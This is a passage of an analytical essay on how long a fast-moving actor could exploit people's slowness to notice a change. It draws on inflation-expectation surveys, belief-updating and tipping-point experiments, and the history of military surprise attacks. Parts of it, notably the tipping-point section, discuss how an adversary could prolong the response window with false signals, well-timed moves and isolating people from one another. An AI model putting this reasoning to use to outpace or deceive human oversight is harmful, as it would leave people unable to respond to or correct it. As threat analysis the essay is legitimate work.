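| Individual consumers, from 2013 | 3.91% (assumed) | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| Professional forecasters, from 1981 | 3.92% | 0.07 | 0.17 |
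| Firms, from 2018 | 3.91% (assumed) | about 0 | 0.48 |

Pfäuti (2025), in *The Inflation Attention Threshold and Inflation Surges (Revised)*, puts the threshold at 4% inflation and finds that attention doubles there. A statistical model that sorts the months into two states without using the inflation rate gives attention levels of 0.19 and 0.33, almost the same as the main estimate. The data also favor a single threshold over several, and Pfäuti found no sign that attention keeps rising with inflation above the threshold. The figures for firms rest on only 23 observations. Korenok and colleagues, whom Pfäuti cites, found a similar threshold of 3.55% in the United States by counting Google searches, and randomized trials in several countries also suggest that people pay more attention when inflation is high.

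An invented example shows how this affects a plan. Everyone expects 2% inflation, and the central bank raises it to either 3% or 6% and keeps it there. Each quarter, people correct 18% of the error in their estimate of inflation if it rises to 3%, and 35% if it rises to 6%. In both cases, they expect inflation to stay at the level they think it is now. The last column shows what a planner who had measured attention only in calm years would predict for the jump to 6%.

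| Quarters after the change | Surprise left at 3% inflation | Surprise left at 6% inflation | Calm-year prediction for 6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 points | 4.00 points | 4.00 points |
| 2 | 0.67 points | 1.69 points | 2.69 points |
| 4 | 0.45 points | 0.71 points | 1.81 points |
| 6 | 0.30 points | 0.30 points | 1.22 points |

The larger jump gives the bank more surprise to exploit throughout the first year, and an actor who needed only the first few weeks would get nearly all of it. After a year and a half, the advantage is gone, and the planner with calm-year data expects four times as much surprise as actually remains.

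Pfäuti derives attention from a simple trade-off between the cost of information and the cost of being wrong:

attention = 1 − cost of information ÷ (2 × stakes × persistence² × uncertainty)

Attention is zero if this comes out negative. Stakes are how much harm a given mistake does, persistence is how long people think a change in inflation lasts, and uncertainty is how unsure they are before they look. High inflation raises attention mostly because it comes with more uncertainty. The rate doesn't matter in itself, so people could ignore inflation that was always high and perfectly steady, because they would already know what it was.

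Pfäuti didn't estimate the effect of higher stakes, but the formula suggests it could be large. If attention starts at 0.18, doubling the stakes raises it to 0.59. People would therefore be much more attentive to an action that threatens their livelihoods or safety than survey respondents are to consumer prices.

### Slow at the start of a surge

During the inflation surge of 2021, people revised their expectations slowly at first and then faster. American inflation crossed Pfäuti's threshold early that year. As inflation built, households and firms expected far less of it than they got. Then their attention rose, and Pfäuti estimates that this accounts for half of the supply-driven inflation that followed, because people who expected higher prices helped bring them about. Across his whole sample, news of disruptions to oil supply raised inflation more than twice as much when attention was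 high. A model fitted to inattentive years would therefore have mispredicted both the effect of an oil shock and how quickly people noticed it.

Expectations were also slow to come down. Once inflation falls below the threshold, people stop paying close attention and are slow to notice the improvement.

Professional forecasters did badly in the surge too. The *Riksbank Evaluation* by Morten Ravn and Carolyn Wilkins, which *Knightian Uncertainty Dispatch* (2026) summarizes, shows that Sweden's central bank kept predicting a return to 2% in 2021 and 2022 while inflation rose. Almost every major central bank made large errors of the same kind. The forecasters could see the current inflation rate but were slow to conclude that it reflected something new, partly because they used models in which inflation always drifts back to target. This is good evidence for the speed argument, since even experts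 with the latest figures can spend many months mistaking a lasting change for a passing one.

But large shocks don't always produce this kind of delay. Chocobar, Claeys and Poplawski-Ribeiro, in *Fiscal Forecasting Rationality Among Expert Forecasters*, studied forecasts of government budget balances in four rich countries from 1993 to 2023. Forecasters generally took in economic and political news in normal times, but were too pessimistic after sudden big shifts such as the financial crisis and the pandemic. Goodspeed found that professional economists predicted more accurately than American consumers only when inflation was low and stable. Consumers did better when it was high or changing from one regime to another, and he puts the dividing line at 3.5%.

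### The relation between revisions and errors breaks

A defender of the speed argument could accept that people learn at varying speeds and build the learning rule into the model. If the rule were stable, the planner could predict the revisions too. Nicola Gennaioli and Andrei Shleifer make a similar claim about diagnostic expectations, a theory in which people overestimate the probability of whatever the latest news has made more likely. They argue that a model with this bias is not subject to the Lucas critique because it accounts for how people will revise their expectations after a policy change.

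Frydman and Stillwagon (2021), in *Market Participants Neither Commit Predictable Errors nor Conform to REH* (the rational expectations hypothesis), tested whether any such rule stays the same over time. They ran Coibion and Gorodnichenko's regression separately for 24 professional forecasters, each with more than 50 usable observations between 1969 and 2014. Over the whole period, 14 of the 24 looked fully rational, with a constant and a slope both statistically indistinguishable from zero. Five appeared to overreact, two appeared to underreact, and three had a constant error in one direction.

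Frydman and Stillwagon then allowed the constant and the slope to change at any date, and kept only the changes that the data supported. All 24 regressions had at least one break. The constant shifted for 23 forecasters and the slope for 15, and the dates, directions and sizes differed widely from person to person. A more common test, which requires the constant and the slope to break at the same time, found breaks for only 13. Even by that count, the relation between revisions and errors changed for more than half of the forecasters.

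The average forecast has the same problem. In *Do Professional Forecasters Make the Same Systematic Forecast Errors Over Time?*, Frydman and Tabor (2025) split the American data by period. The slope was 1.117 in the 1970s, just short of statistical significance, and 0.072 from 1980 to 2019, with a standard error of 0.139. In the sticky-information model, those slopes mean that about 53% of forecasters failed to update each quarter in the 1970s and about 7% in the later period. When Frydman and Tabor estimated the period boundaries from the data, the slope was significantly positive only from the spring of 1972 to the beginning of 1974.

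Stillwagon dates the sluggishness differently. In a 2026 article described in *Knightian Uncertainty Dispatch*, he found that the average forecast underreacted only after 1999, while individual forecasters overreacted in every period. The breaks he found coincide with changes of leadership at the Federal Reserve, which suggests that forecasters have to learn how each new chair will behave. His methods differed from Frydman and Tabor's, as did the years he covered, somewhat, and the two sets of dates can't both be right. But they all agree that 1.19 is an average over periods that had little in common.

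Frydman and Tabor's dates are compatible with Pfäuti's finding that people were more attentive when inflation was high, as it was for much of the 1970s. Pfäuti measures how far people revise their expectations after an error, while the slope measures whether they revised them far enough. People in the 1970s could have revised further than people in the 1990s and still have fallen short, because inflation itself was changing so much more.

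The slope is an imperfect measure of how slowly people revise. Frydman and Stillwagon show that it can be positive even when everyone is rational and fully informed, if inflation switches between regimes that tend to last.

### The response window is also a prediction

An actor can plan how long its own action will take, but it has to estimate the response window, T, from past behavior, and that estimate is a behavioral model like any other. People formed the habit of revising their expectations slowly when inattention did them little harm. A large enough action makes inattention harmful, so it can end the habit that the actor was relying on for time.

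The actor therefore can't read T off a table of past delays. Forecasters' performance in 2021 suggests that T can still be long even when the change is large. The uncertainty about T is smallest for actions of a size that people have seen before. For an unprecedented action, the actor would be using data from calm years to predict how quickly people react to an emergency.

### What surveys leave out

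Most of the evidence is about inflation, because surveys have covered it longest, and most of that evidence comes from periods of low inflation. By Pfäuti's measure, US inflation was below the threshold about 70% of the time between 1978 and 2024. Most people lose little by being wrong about next year's price level, so inflation surveys are a poor guide to how fast people would revise their beliefs about a bank failure or an attack.

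Surveys also record what people say, which may differ from what they believe or do. *The Formation of Expectations, Inflation, and the Phillips Curve* (Coibion, Gorodnichenko and Kamdar, 2018) recounts that economists distrusted survey answers for decades, partly because early studies found that the answers were of little use for predicting what individuals did. Most economists have since become more willing to use them, but Baley and Turén's evidence on forecasters is a new reason for caution.

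Another difficulty is what economists call the peso problem. If people think a currency may collapse and it doesn't, their forecasts will look biased afterwards, even though the risk was real. The same can happen with any rare event, so apparent errors in calm years may partly reflect fears of events that never happened. An actor who takes those errors for ignorance could find that people had already considered its move.

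The largest gap in the survey evidence is in timing. The Survey of Professional Forecasters is quarterly, so an economist who changed her mind within an hour of some news looks the same as one who took ten weeks. The Michigan survey reaches each household at most twice, so researchers can't follow one household's revisions for long. Even Baley and Turén, who knew the exact date of each revision, worked with monthly data because there were few weekly updates.

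Applying the quarterly estimate to shorter periods can give implausible results. If 54% of people fail to update in a quarter and the rest do so at a steady pace, fewer than 1% update on any given day. That may fairly describe how economists revise their inflation forecasts, but people respond much faster to news that their bank has closed.

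## Experiments: how people detect a change and coordinate on a new behavior

People may leave their forecasts unchanged because they distrust the news or because they never heard it. An experiment lets researchers distinguish these reasons, which a survey alone does not, because they control who hears the news.

### Telling people what inflation is

*Tell Me Something I Don't Already Know* (Weber, Candia and colleagues, 2025) compares experiments on households and firms in several countries between 2012 and 2023. In a typical experiment, people forecast inflation for the next 12 months. A randomly chosen group then read one publicly available fact, such as the latest inflation rate or the central bank's target, and everybody forecast again.

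Weber and colleagues fitted a line relating people's second inflation forecasts to their first ones, and compared its slope for people who had received information and people who hadn't. A flatter line means people relied less on their first forecast. Among American households in 2018, the slope was 0.85 without information and about 0.2 with it. Information therefore reduced the weight on the first forecast by roughly three-quarters, which makes the response about 0.75. A household that expected 8% inflation and read something pointing to 4% would move to 5% with a response of 0.75, but only to 7% with a response of 0.25.

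| Group | Response at low inflation | Response at high inflation |
|---|---|---|
| US households | 0.75 (2018) | 0.25 (late 2021) |
| US firms | 0.73 (2019) | 0.52 (2023) |
| Italian firms | 0.45 (2012–2021) | 0.04 (2021–2023) |
| New Zealand firms | 0.35 to 0.95 (2014–2019) | |
| Uruguayan firms | | about 0 (2018–2023) |

Across all the trials, the fitted response is about 0.6 when inflation is 2% and falls to zero at 11.5%. The samples of American firms were too small to rule out that their response stayed the same. The Uruguayan firms gave their second forecast a month later, so some of the effect may have faded by then.

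People respond less to information about inflation when inflation matters more, probably because they already know it. In early 2023, over 60% of euro area households reported paying more attention to inflation than a year before. In late 2022, those who paid little attention still responded to the latest figure (by 0.19), while those who paid close attention didn't respond. This agrees with the attention threshold that Pfäuti found in survey data.

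Weber and colleagues checked other explanations for the weaker response. If people had become more confident in their own forecasts, their stated uncertainty should have fallen, but it stayed flat or rose slightly. Distrust of official figures doesn't fit either, because trust in American institutions had been declining since the early 2000s, long before the response weakened. People did come to think that inflation lasts longer. That could explain why the latest inflation rate affected their expectations less, but not why official forecasts of future inflation also had less effect.

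These results help explain why forecasts in surveys adjust slowly. In a calm year, one true sentence was enough to make American households abandon most of what they had believed a few minutes earlier. They had been uninformed rather than stubborn, so an actor can rely on their slowness only as long as nobody informs them. Some of the effect had worn off three months later, which helps an actor whose first move is in the news only briefly.

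Households also learned about inflation faster than about the Federal Reserve's policy. As inflation rose, their response to the latest inflation rate shrank much more than their response to the Fed's inflation target.

### Vague evidence moves fewer people

In *State-Dependent Sticky Expectations*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, Eva, Lamla and Pfajfar (2025) varied the quality of the information they gave households. In December 2022 they showed American households an average professional forecast of 3.7% inflation. One group also read that most forecasts fell between 2.9% and 4.8%, and another read that they ranged from 1.7% to 7.1%. In July 2023 they ran a similar trial in Germany.

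Among Americans, 62% of those who saw the narrow range changed their own forecast, compared with 45% of those who saw the wide range. In Germany, where the two ranges differed less, the shares were 77% and 70%. Among people who changed their forecast, the size of the change was not statistically different between the two groups. Under Bayes' rule, everyone should change their forecast, and a wider range should lead everyone to change it less.

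So an actor who makes the evidence less clear may reduce the number of people who react without making those who do react any less alarmed. The wording of the question could explain part of this. Eva and colleagues reminded people of their earlier forecast and asked whether they wanted to adjust it, which invites a yes or a no. Even with no new information, 24% of Americans and 38% of Germans changed their answer.

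People were also more likely to update when the professional inflation forecast was higher than their own. Higher inflation is bad news for most households. If people treat other bad news the same way, more of them will update after a threatening move than after a reassuring one.

### Red urns and blue urns

Inflation experiments can't show whether people react too much or too little, because nobody knows the right forecast in advance. *Detecting Regime Shifts* (Massey and Wu, 2005) avoided this problem with a game in which Bayes' rule gives the correct answer. A computer drew balls from an urn containing mostly red ones. Before any draw, it could switch permanently to an urn containing mostly blue ones. Participants saw the balls one at a time and judged whether the switch had happened.

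The game varied in the makeup of the two urns and the chance of a switch between them. The urns could be very different (90% red against 10% red), which made each ball a precise signal, or similar (60% against 40%), which made it a noisy one. The chance of a switch before each draw ranged from 2% to 20%. Massey and Wu told participants the makeup of the urns and the chance of a switch, and kept both on the screen.

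In the first study, 40 people at the University of Chicago estimated the probability of a switch after every ball. A blue ball should typically have raised their estimate by about 16 percentage points, but they raised it by about 8. Massey and Wu's main claim, however, is that people pay too much attention to the balls and too little to the system that produces them. If so, people should underreact most when signals are precise and switches are common, and overreact most when signals are noisy and switches are rare.

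The first study supports this only in part. With precise signals and frequent switches, people moved 12 points when they should have moved 23. With noisy signals and rare switches, they moved 2 points instead of 6, which is a smaller gap in points but a larger one in proportion. The second study is more convincing because Massey and Wu chose sequences of balls for which Bayes' rule gave nearly the same probability in every condition. People's probabilities still tended to be too low in the precise, unstable games and too high in the noisy, stable ones. For 29 of the 32 participants, most comparisons went in the predicted direction.

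In the third study, 50 students predicted the color of the next ball and earned nine cents for each correct answer. The best strategy is to predict blue once a switch from the red urn is more likely than not. In the noisiest, most stable game, students first predicted blue when the true probability of a switch averaged only 11%. Two blue balls in a row at the start would raise the probability to that level, but an ideal observer would wait for seven in a row. Some students may have guessed blue for variety, since even the red urn produced blue balls 40% of the time.

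In the most precise and unstable game, the average was 90%, but the delay was short because each ball there carries a lot of evidence. After a run of red balls, a single blue one raises the probability from about 22% to about 78%, and a second raises it to about 97%. An average of 90% therefore means that many students waited for one more ball than they needed. This underreaction would give a fast actor very little time.

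An unprecedented action that comes in calm times and leaves only faint traces resembles the noisy, stable game, in which people were too quick to suspect a change. One that comes during a crisis, when much else is already changing, is closer to the precise, unstable game, in which they were too slow. An open and dramatic break with a long-standing pattern fits neither game, because the signal is precise but the setting is stable. Going by Massey and Wu's results, the precise signal would tend to make people react too slowly, while the stable setting would tend to make them react too quickly.

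The participants also knew what both urns contained. A new kind of action is more like a green ball drawn when the old urn had none. People can tell at once that the urn has changed, but not what to expect next.

The stakes in these games were small. In the first study, participants earned $11.62 on average, and perfect reasoning would have earned them $14.23. People might take more care when a mistake could ruin them, though Massey and Wu mention that people with a vested interest in the old regime may be slower to accept that it has ended.

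### Surprise speeds up learning

Under the adaptive expectations rule, people adjust their forecast by the same fraction λ of every error. *A Mixture of Delta-Rules Approximation to Bayesian Inference in Change-Point Problems* illustrates the weakness of such a rule with an invented stock. Its price varies around $10 with a standard deviation of $1, until a court case suddenly moves the average to $20. A trader using a rule of this kind forecasts the price well before the jump but badly just after it.

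*An Approximately Bayesian Delta-Rule Model Explains the Dynamics of Belief Updating* (Nassar, Wilson and colleagues, 2010) reports an experiment in which participants predicted the next number in a noisy series whose average occasionally jumped. They learned faster just after a surprising number, which suggested that the average had jumped, and more slowly when the series looked stable.

*Catecholaminergic Regulation of Learning Rate in a Dynamic Environment* gives the formula for a model of this kind, in which a variable learning rate replaces λ:

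learning rate = C + (1 − C) × U

C is the probability that the average has just jumped, given the latest number. U reflects how unsure the person already was about the average. When C is close to 1, the person discards the old prediction and adopts the latest number. Bayes' rule gives C from H, the chance of a jump before each number:

C = H × P(number if jump) ÷ [H × P(number if jump) + (1 − H) × P(number if no jump)]

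In this invented example, the numbers lie between 0 and 300, a person predicts 150, and numbers normally fall around the prediction with a standard deviation of 20. H is 10%, U is 0.2, and after a jump every number is equally likely. The last column applies the learning rate from the first row to all three cases. A planner who had watched this person only in calm periods would do the same.

| Next number | Probability of a jump | Learning rate | New prediction | Planner's forecast of it |
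|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | 2% | 0.22 | 152 | 152 |
| 210 | 63% | 0.70 | 192 | 163 |
| 250 | nearly 100% | 1.00 | 250 | 172 |

The planner is right about the small surprise but badly wrong about the large ones. These experiments suggest that ordinary people behave somewhat like the ideal observer of detection theory, at least in a simple, often-repeated task where they have learned to expect jumps. Someone who has never seen a jump would start with a much lower H, but a low H delays the reaction only to moderate surprises. With H at one in a million, the number 250 in the example would leave C at only about 4%, while a number twelve standard deviations from an earlier prediction would make a jump practically certain.

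### How groups switch

After people notice a change, they may still need to re-coordinate. This means that many of them switch from one mutually expected behavior to another, each because they expect the others to switch.

Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, created naming conventions in online groups and then tried to overturn them. Members met in changing pairs and earned money if both gave the same name to a face in a photograph, so each group soon settled on one name. Then a minority recruited by the researchers began using a different name and never gave it up. Minorities smaller than about a quarter of their group failed, while larger ones consistently overturned the established name.

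A simple model, invented for illustration, shows why there is a threshold. Everyone outside the minority remembers the names used by their last eleven partners and chooses whichever was more common. If c is the committed share and x is the share of the others who have switched, the chance that a partner uses the new name is:

p = c + (1 − c) × x

After eleven more meetings, x becomes the probability that at least six of eleven partners used the new name. With c at 25%, that probability is 3% at first. But the few people who switch make the new name more common, which leads a few more to switch. The table shows the share of uncommitted people who have switched after each round of eleven meetings.

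| Round | 23% committed | 25% committed | 30% committed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 3% | 8% |
| 4 | 4% | 8% | 47% |
| 8 | 4% | 12% | 100% |
| 12 | 4% | 19% | 100% |
| 14 | 4% | 31% | 100% |
| 16 | 4% | 73% | 100% |
| 17 | 4% | 99% | 100% |

The threshold in this model is slightly over 24%. With 23% committed, the change stalls almost immediately. With 25%, less than a fifth of the others switch in the first twelve rounds, and nearly all the rest switch in the next five. With 30%, the whole process takes six rounds. The threshold depends on how much people remember, and falls to 11% if they consider only their last three partners. Centola and colleagues also expect the critical share to differ between settings.

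This threshold can help or hurt a fast actor. If fewer people than the threshold have understood what the actor is doing, the group may never respond, however long those people have known. But just above the threshold, the group's past behavior predicts poorly what it will do next. An observer who extrapolated from rounds 4 to 12 of the middle column would expect the old name to last much longer than it does.

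### Why behavior can lag behind private beliefs

In the naming game, neither name is better, but when someone breaks an old pattern, people may all have good reason to change their behavior and still wait for others to change first.

Suppose that two people who both keep the old behavior get 1 each, two who both adopt the new behavior get 1 + g, and two who do different things get nothing. If a person expects a share s of the others to switch, switching is worth s × (1 + g) and staying is worth 1 − s. Switching pays only if

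s > 1 ÷ (2 + g)

When the two behaviors are equally good (g = 0), a person will switch only if they expect more than half of the others to. This threshold falls to a third if the new behavior is twice as good, and to a fifth if it is four times as good. But someone who expects nobody else to switch will keep the old behavior however large g becomes. Private opinion can therefore shift a long way without any visible change in behavior, while the number of people needed to start a general switch keeps falling.

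*Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* (Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler, 2020) tested a threshold model of this kind in the laboratory. Participants' preferences gradually shifted away from an established norm, but anyone who broke it was penalized. The model correctly predicted whether a group would abandon the norm in 96% of cases. Many groups kept a norm that had become harmful to them, and most of these could abandon it when the researchers helped members reach a shared understanding that change would benefit them.

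Such groups lack common knowledge, a state in which everyone knows a fact, knows that others know it, and so on. A conspicuous event can create it immediately because everyone sees the event and sees others watching. A fast, open attack on a whole population might do the same, removing the delay in coordination that the attacker was counting on. Many small actions against separate people would be less likely to create common knowledge, even if every victim noticed.

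An actor can't estimate how close people were to changing their behavior from a model fitted to what they did while they were waiting. The actor would need to know what people privately want and what they believe about one another.

All these groups performed an unchanging task for small payments, and nobody tried to stop them from learning what the others were doing. The urn switched by chance rather than when participants were least likely to notice, and the inflation figures that Weber and colleagues used were true. A real adversary could plant false signals, time its moves to coincide with other disturbances, or cut people off from one another. If it could make each alarmed person believe that everyone else was calm, the response window would last as long as the deception did, even if everybody had noticed the first move at once.

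## Surprise in war: how large the advantage is and how long it lasts

An army planning a surprise attack hides its preparations and tries to strike while the enemy is unready and still behaving as it did in peacetime. It may have only hours to do so. Military historians have studied enough of these attacks to estimate roughly how much the attacker gains and how long the gain lasts.

War is normally a contest in which each side tries to spoil the other's plans. In *Theory of Surprise*, James Wirtz, a political scientist who studies intelligence failures, argues that surprise can bring such a large gain because it temporarily removes the active opponent. The attacker can then work out when a unit will reach its target from the speed of its vehicles, without allowing for roadblocks, blown bridges or artillery. Wirtz quotes the strategist Edward Luttwak, who wrote that without a reacting enemy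 war becomes "mere administration".

Surprise attack is the military form of the speed argument. The attacker predicts that people who don't know they are under attack will carry on with their routine, which is much easier than predicting how they would fight. Commando raids depend on this because commandos are lightly armed, usually outnumbered, and would lose a pitched battle against competent regular troops. They therefore plan to reach the target before anyone opposes them.

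The time without opposition can be very short. The first wave of Japanese aircraft at Pearl Harbor in December 1941 apparently suffered few losses. By the time the second wave left, about two hours later, Japan had lost 29 aircraft, even though the first wave had damaged the island's defenses. On September 11, 2001, passengers on the fourth hijacked airliner learned by phone what was probably going to happen to them, acted together, and stopped the hijackers from completing the mission, all within a single flight. There were too few hijackers to control a plane full of people who resisted, and sending more would have raised the risk of discovery.

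### What the battle records show

In 1969 the historian Barton Whaley completed a study of surprise and deception in 169 operations from 16 wars between 1914 and 1966. Van Vleet (1985), a US Army major, reanalyzed these cases in his master's thesis, *Tactical Military Deception*. He counted an attack as a success if it ended in a clear or overwhelming victory. Strategic operations were the first in a war or on a new or dormant front. Tactical operations were smaller battles.

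| Attacks | Cases | Clear or overwhelming victories |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic, with deception (47 of 52 involved surprise) | 52 | 71% |
| Strategic, surprise without deception | 8 | 63% |
| Tactical, with deception (most involved surprise) | 21 | 57% |
| Tactical, surprise without deception | 18 | 56% |
| Tactical, neither surprise nor deception | 54 | 24% |

In the tactical battles, attackers who achieved surprise through deception outnumbered the defenders by about 1.2 to 1 on average, compared with 1.4 to 1 where there was neither surprise nor deception, so a larger numerical advantage doesn't explain their success. The defenders suffered 4.75 casualties for each one the attackers suffered, compared with 1.17 in the battles with neither. These figures count prisoners as casualties, and the highest ratios come mostly from units that were cut off and surrendered together.

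The contrast between 71% and 24% exaggerates the effect of surprise, because it compares the opening strokes of campaigns with ordinary battles. A fairer comparison, between tactical battles only, is about 56% against 24%. Even this gap may be too wide. Whaley meant his strategic list to be complete, but he picked the tactical and comparison battles from a much larger number. Van Vleet acknowledges that these battles aren't random samples and that tests of statistical significance would be inappropriate. Historians are also more likely to write about a trick that worked than one that made no difference.

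The advantage of surprise is also hard to measure because armies are easiest to surprise when they are badly prepared or badly informed, and such armies tend to lose anyway. Two American landings in the Pacific show the problem. On Tinian in 1944, more than 8,000 Japanese defenders knew that the Americans would land that day. The island had only three beaches, one of them behind coral that existing landing craft couldn't cross. The Americans modified some smaller craft to cross it and staged a feint at another beach, which drew most of the Japanese reserves to the far end of the island. The Americans had only 16 men killed in the first 16 hours and secured the island on the eighth day.

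On Iwo Jima the following year, the Japanese knew roughly when the attack would come and which three Marine divisions would take part. Two postponements gave them an extra month to dig, and they built the strongest defenses the Americans met in the Pacific. American casualties exceeded Japanese ones, which was rare. Iwo Jima counts as a case where deception failed to achieve surprise, but the extra month would have made the battle costly even if the deception had worked.

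Tinian is good evidence for the speed argument. The defenders had placed their troops according to what landing craft could do until then, and the Americans were ashore before the defenders could correct the mistake. Although the landing was new, the Americans needed only to know where the defenders already were and to expect them to respond to a feint in the usual way. They didn't have to predict how people would react to something new.

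The result of a battle also depends on when it is measured. At Cambrai in 1917, the British used 324 tanks and advanced 10,000 yards in a day. Van Vleet notes that they took more ground that day than in the preceding four months at the Third Battle of Ypres. Ten days after the attack began, a German counterattack retook much of that ground.

### How quickly the advantage fades

Trevor Dupuy, an American military analyst, developed a model that calculates each side's combat power from its troops, weapons and circumstances, and increases the power of a side that achieves surprise. The Dupuy Institute's *The Combat Value of Surprise* (2016) gives the net effect as a factor of about 2.24 for complete surprise and 1.10 for minor surprise. In the model, the effect lasts three days and declines by a third each day.

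The table applies these figures to an invented battle in which 10,000 attackers completely surprise 15,000 equally good defenders. In this example, the bonus shrinks each day by a third of its original size. The calculation leaves out losses, reinforcements and the benefits of defending.

| Day | Factor for minor surprise | Factor for complete surprise | Attackers' effective strength | Ratio to the defenders |
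|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 2.24 | 22,400 | 1.49 |
| 2 | 1.07 | 1.83 | 18,300 | 1.22 |
| 3 | 1.03 | 1.41 | 14,100 | 0.94 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 10,000 | 0.67 |

The attackers are stronger than the defenders for the first two days and weaker from the third. Half of the bonus falls on the first day. If they can destroy the defending force or reach a decisive objective within two days, they may win a battle they would otherwise lose. If they need a week, they will spend most of it outnumbered three to two, with no advantage left. Minor surprise wouldn't have made them stronger even on the first day.

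These numbers are less exact than they look. Dupuy compared the results of real battles with his model's predictions and judged for himself how much of the difference was due to surprise, but he never validated the values against his data. Any other advantage that surprised armies tended to lack, such as good leadership, could have been counted as part of the effect of surprise. Analysts also had to judge whether each surprise had been complete, substantial or minor, presumably knowing who had won.

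In a 2004 study for the Pentagon, Dupuy's institute compared the value of surprise with the value of knowing more than the enemy about the battlefield. Woodford, in *Dupuy's Verities*, reports that both helped, and that surprise added a larger benefit on top of that from better information. Better information seemed useful mainly for preventing surprise by the enemy. Woodford calls the results tentative, and nobody has funded a follow-up. They support Dupuy's view that surprise matters a great deal, but they don't confirm the three-day timetable.

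Three days is also an estimate for troops who already know how to fight the kind of attack they face and need only to recover from the shock. A new weapon can keep its advantage for longer because the other side has to invent an answer, and how much longer depends on when it starts looking for one. Van Vleet describes how German bombers in the Second World War used a radio beam to find British targets, until the British learned of it and sent false signals that drew the bombers off course. The Germans switched to a second system, but the British had found out about it in advance and had a jammer ready. The Germans brought in a third, and the British built a device against that too. When the Germans gave all their navigation equipment to a single squadron that marked targets for the rest, the British lit decoy fires, and many bombs fell on empty fields.

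The British held back chaff, strips of aluminum foil that confuse radar, for several difficult years because the Germans could have picked up the strips, worked out the principle and used it against them. When the British finally dropped it, together with jamming, the effect was so strong that Germany assigned about 4,000 engineers, some 90% of its specialists, to the problem. That work distracted the Germans from developing microwave radar, which the Allies were already using. So a surprise can keep helping the side that used it even after the victim has noticed, if the response uses up people who were needed elsewhere. But an actor with such a trick has to decide when to use it, and waiting also risks letting the other side discover it independently.

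### Why attacks succeed despite warning

*Strategic Surprise—Always?* (INSS, 2024), by the military historian Azar Gat, lists 13 wars and invasions of the 20th century that began with an attempt at surprise, from Japan's attack on Russia in 1904 to Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990. Gat says that the list includes every such attempt and that all of them achieved surprise. Attempts at surprise in the middle of a war, when everyone is on guard, have a mixed record.

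Failed attempts at surprise may be missing from the record. Gat replies that historians know the wars of that century too well to have missed any. But if a government discovered a planned attack and the attacker called it off, there was no war for historians to study. Attackers can also wait until the victim looks unprepared, which Gat doesn't think makes the record any less striking. It does matter for a fast actor, though, because an actor in a hurry gives up the advantage of watching and postponing.

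Most of these attacks weren't especially fast before the shooting started. A land invasion requires masses of troops, fuel and ammunition near the border, and in almost every case the victim could see them. Part of Gat's explanation comes from Richard Betts and Ephraim Kam, two scholars of surprise attack. War is rare, so a country can't stay on high alert all the time, and repeated false alarms make people ignore the next one. Eli Zeira, who headed Israeli military intelligence in 1973, compared the problem to having two parrots. One predicts war every day and the other predicts peace, and the second has been right for thousands of days in a row.

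Observers who see a military buildup may also explain it as something other than preparation for an attack. In 1990, American and Kuwaiti officials thought Iraq was trying to frighten Kuwait into giving up a disputed oil field. In 1973, Israeli intelligence took the Egyptian buildup for an exercise, because Egypt had held such exercises for years, and thought Syria was building up its forces out of fear of an Israeli attack. In 1941, Stalin thought Germany might be bluffing or afraid of the Soviet Union. Each explanation fitted the other side's past behavior.

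In these cases, the victims kept their old expectations for weeks despite strong evidence, much as forecasters did during the inflation of 2021. This supports the idea that people can be slow to revise their expectations, even when the stakes are very high. However, the attackers had that time because the evidence was ambiguous, not because they moved fast, and a single good source can remove ambiguity. In February 2022, American intelligence announced that Russia was about to invade Ukraine and named a date that was two days early. Gat thinks such precision may point to a source inside the Russian leadership. Ukraine's government still believed that Russia was bluffing.

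Michael Handel noticed that the riskier a plan looks, the less seriously its victim takes the warnings, which makes the plan less risky. *Michael Handel, October 7, and The Theory of Surprise* (Wirtz, 2024) applies this idea to the Hamas attack on Israel in 2023. Israeli intelligence reportedly had a copy of the plan at least a year earlier. In July 2023 an analyst warned that Hamas was training for parts of it, and border monitors reported rehearsals for breaching the fence. Officials accepted most of these reports as accurate but thought Hamas was too weak to carry out the plan.

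They were right about how Hamas would do against an alert army, but they hadn't considered what it could do if the army wasn't there. On October 7, about 4,000 attackers crossed the border at some 30 places while the units guarding it were at half strength because of a holiday. They killed about 1,200 people and took more than 250 hostages.

If an action is unlike any in the data, the attacker therefore has little evidence about what will follow, and the victim has little reason to believe that anyone would try it. Handel's paradox helps the attacker only until the attack begins, because the victim then knows the threat is real.

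### How the surprised side recovers

In Gat's cases the attackers always achieved surprise, but the wars that followed went much less well for them. Germany and Japan, which attacked in 1941, and North Korea, which attacked in 1950, later lost by force what they had taken. So did Iraq, in both Iran and Kuwait, and Argentina in the Falkland Islands. Israel captured the Sinai peninsula in 1956 but gave it up the next year under international pressure. The clearest lasting successes came from attackers who could have won without surprise, such as the Soviet Union in Czechoslovakia in 1968, or who crippled the other side's ability to respond, as Israel did by destroying Egypt's air force in 1967.

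Wirtz argues that these reversals happen because surprise appeals most to the weaker side, which can use it to make gains it couldn't make in an open fight. Once the surprise fades, relative strength decides the outcome. This limits what the record can show about actors in general, since many of these attackers lost because they were weak, and a stronger one might have kept its gains. But a stronger attacker also needs surprise less. Wirtz observes that strong states often prefer to announce their plans and rely on the threat, as the United States did with the Taliban in 2001.

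In the largest wars, the victims of surprise took months to recover. The Red Army lost millions of men in the first months after Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941, but by December it was driving the Germans back from Moscow. Six months after Pearl Harbor, Japan tried to ambush the American navy near Midway. By then the Americans were familiar with the idea of a carrier attack in the waters around Hawaii, and their intelligence service had discovered the plan, and Japan was badly defeated. The Soviet Union had room to retreat, the United States had an ocean between it and Japan, and both had factories and recruits that the first attack couldn't reach. A small country without these advantages might not have been able to recover.

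Israel in 1973 came closer to that position. Its intelligence service didn't expect war, but in the week before the attack the army increased its tanks on the Golan Heights from 77 to 177 because the Syrian forces opposite were so large. Earlier that year it had also moved a reserve brigade's equipment closer to the front. Gat credits these two decisions with saving the Golan. Because the army had prepared for what Syria could do, it had some protection even though the forecast of Syria's intentions was wrong. An attacker who relies on the victim's expectations being wrong can still meet a defense that doesn't depend on them.

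In *Transformation and Strategic Surprise* (2005), Colin Gray, a strategist who advised the American and British governments, argued as a general principle that no country could make itself immune to surprise, but that countries could limit its effects. He found few cases in history in which strategic surprise had produced decisive victory.

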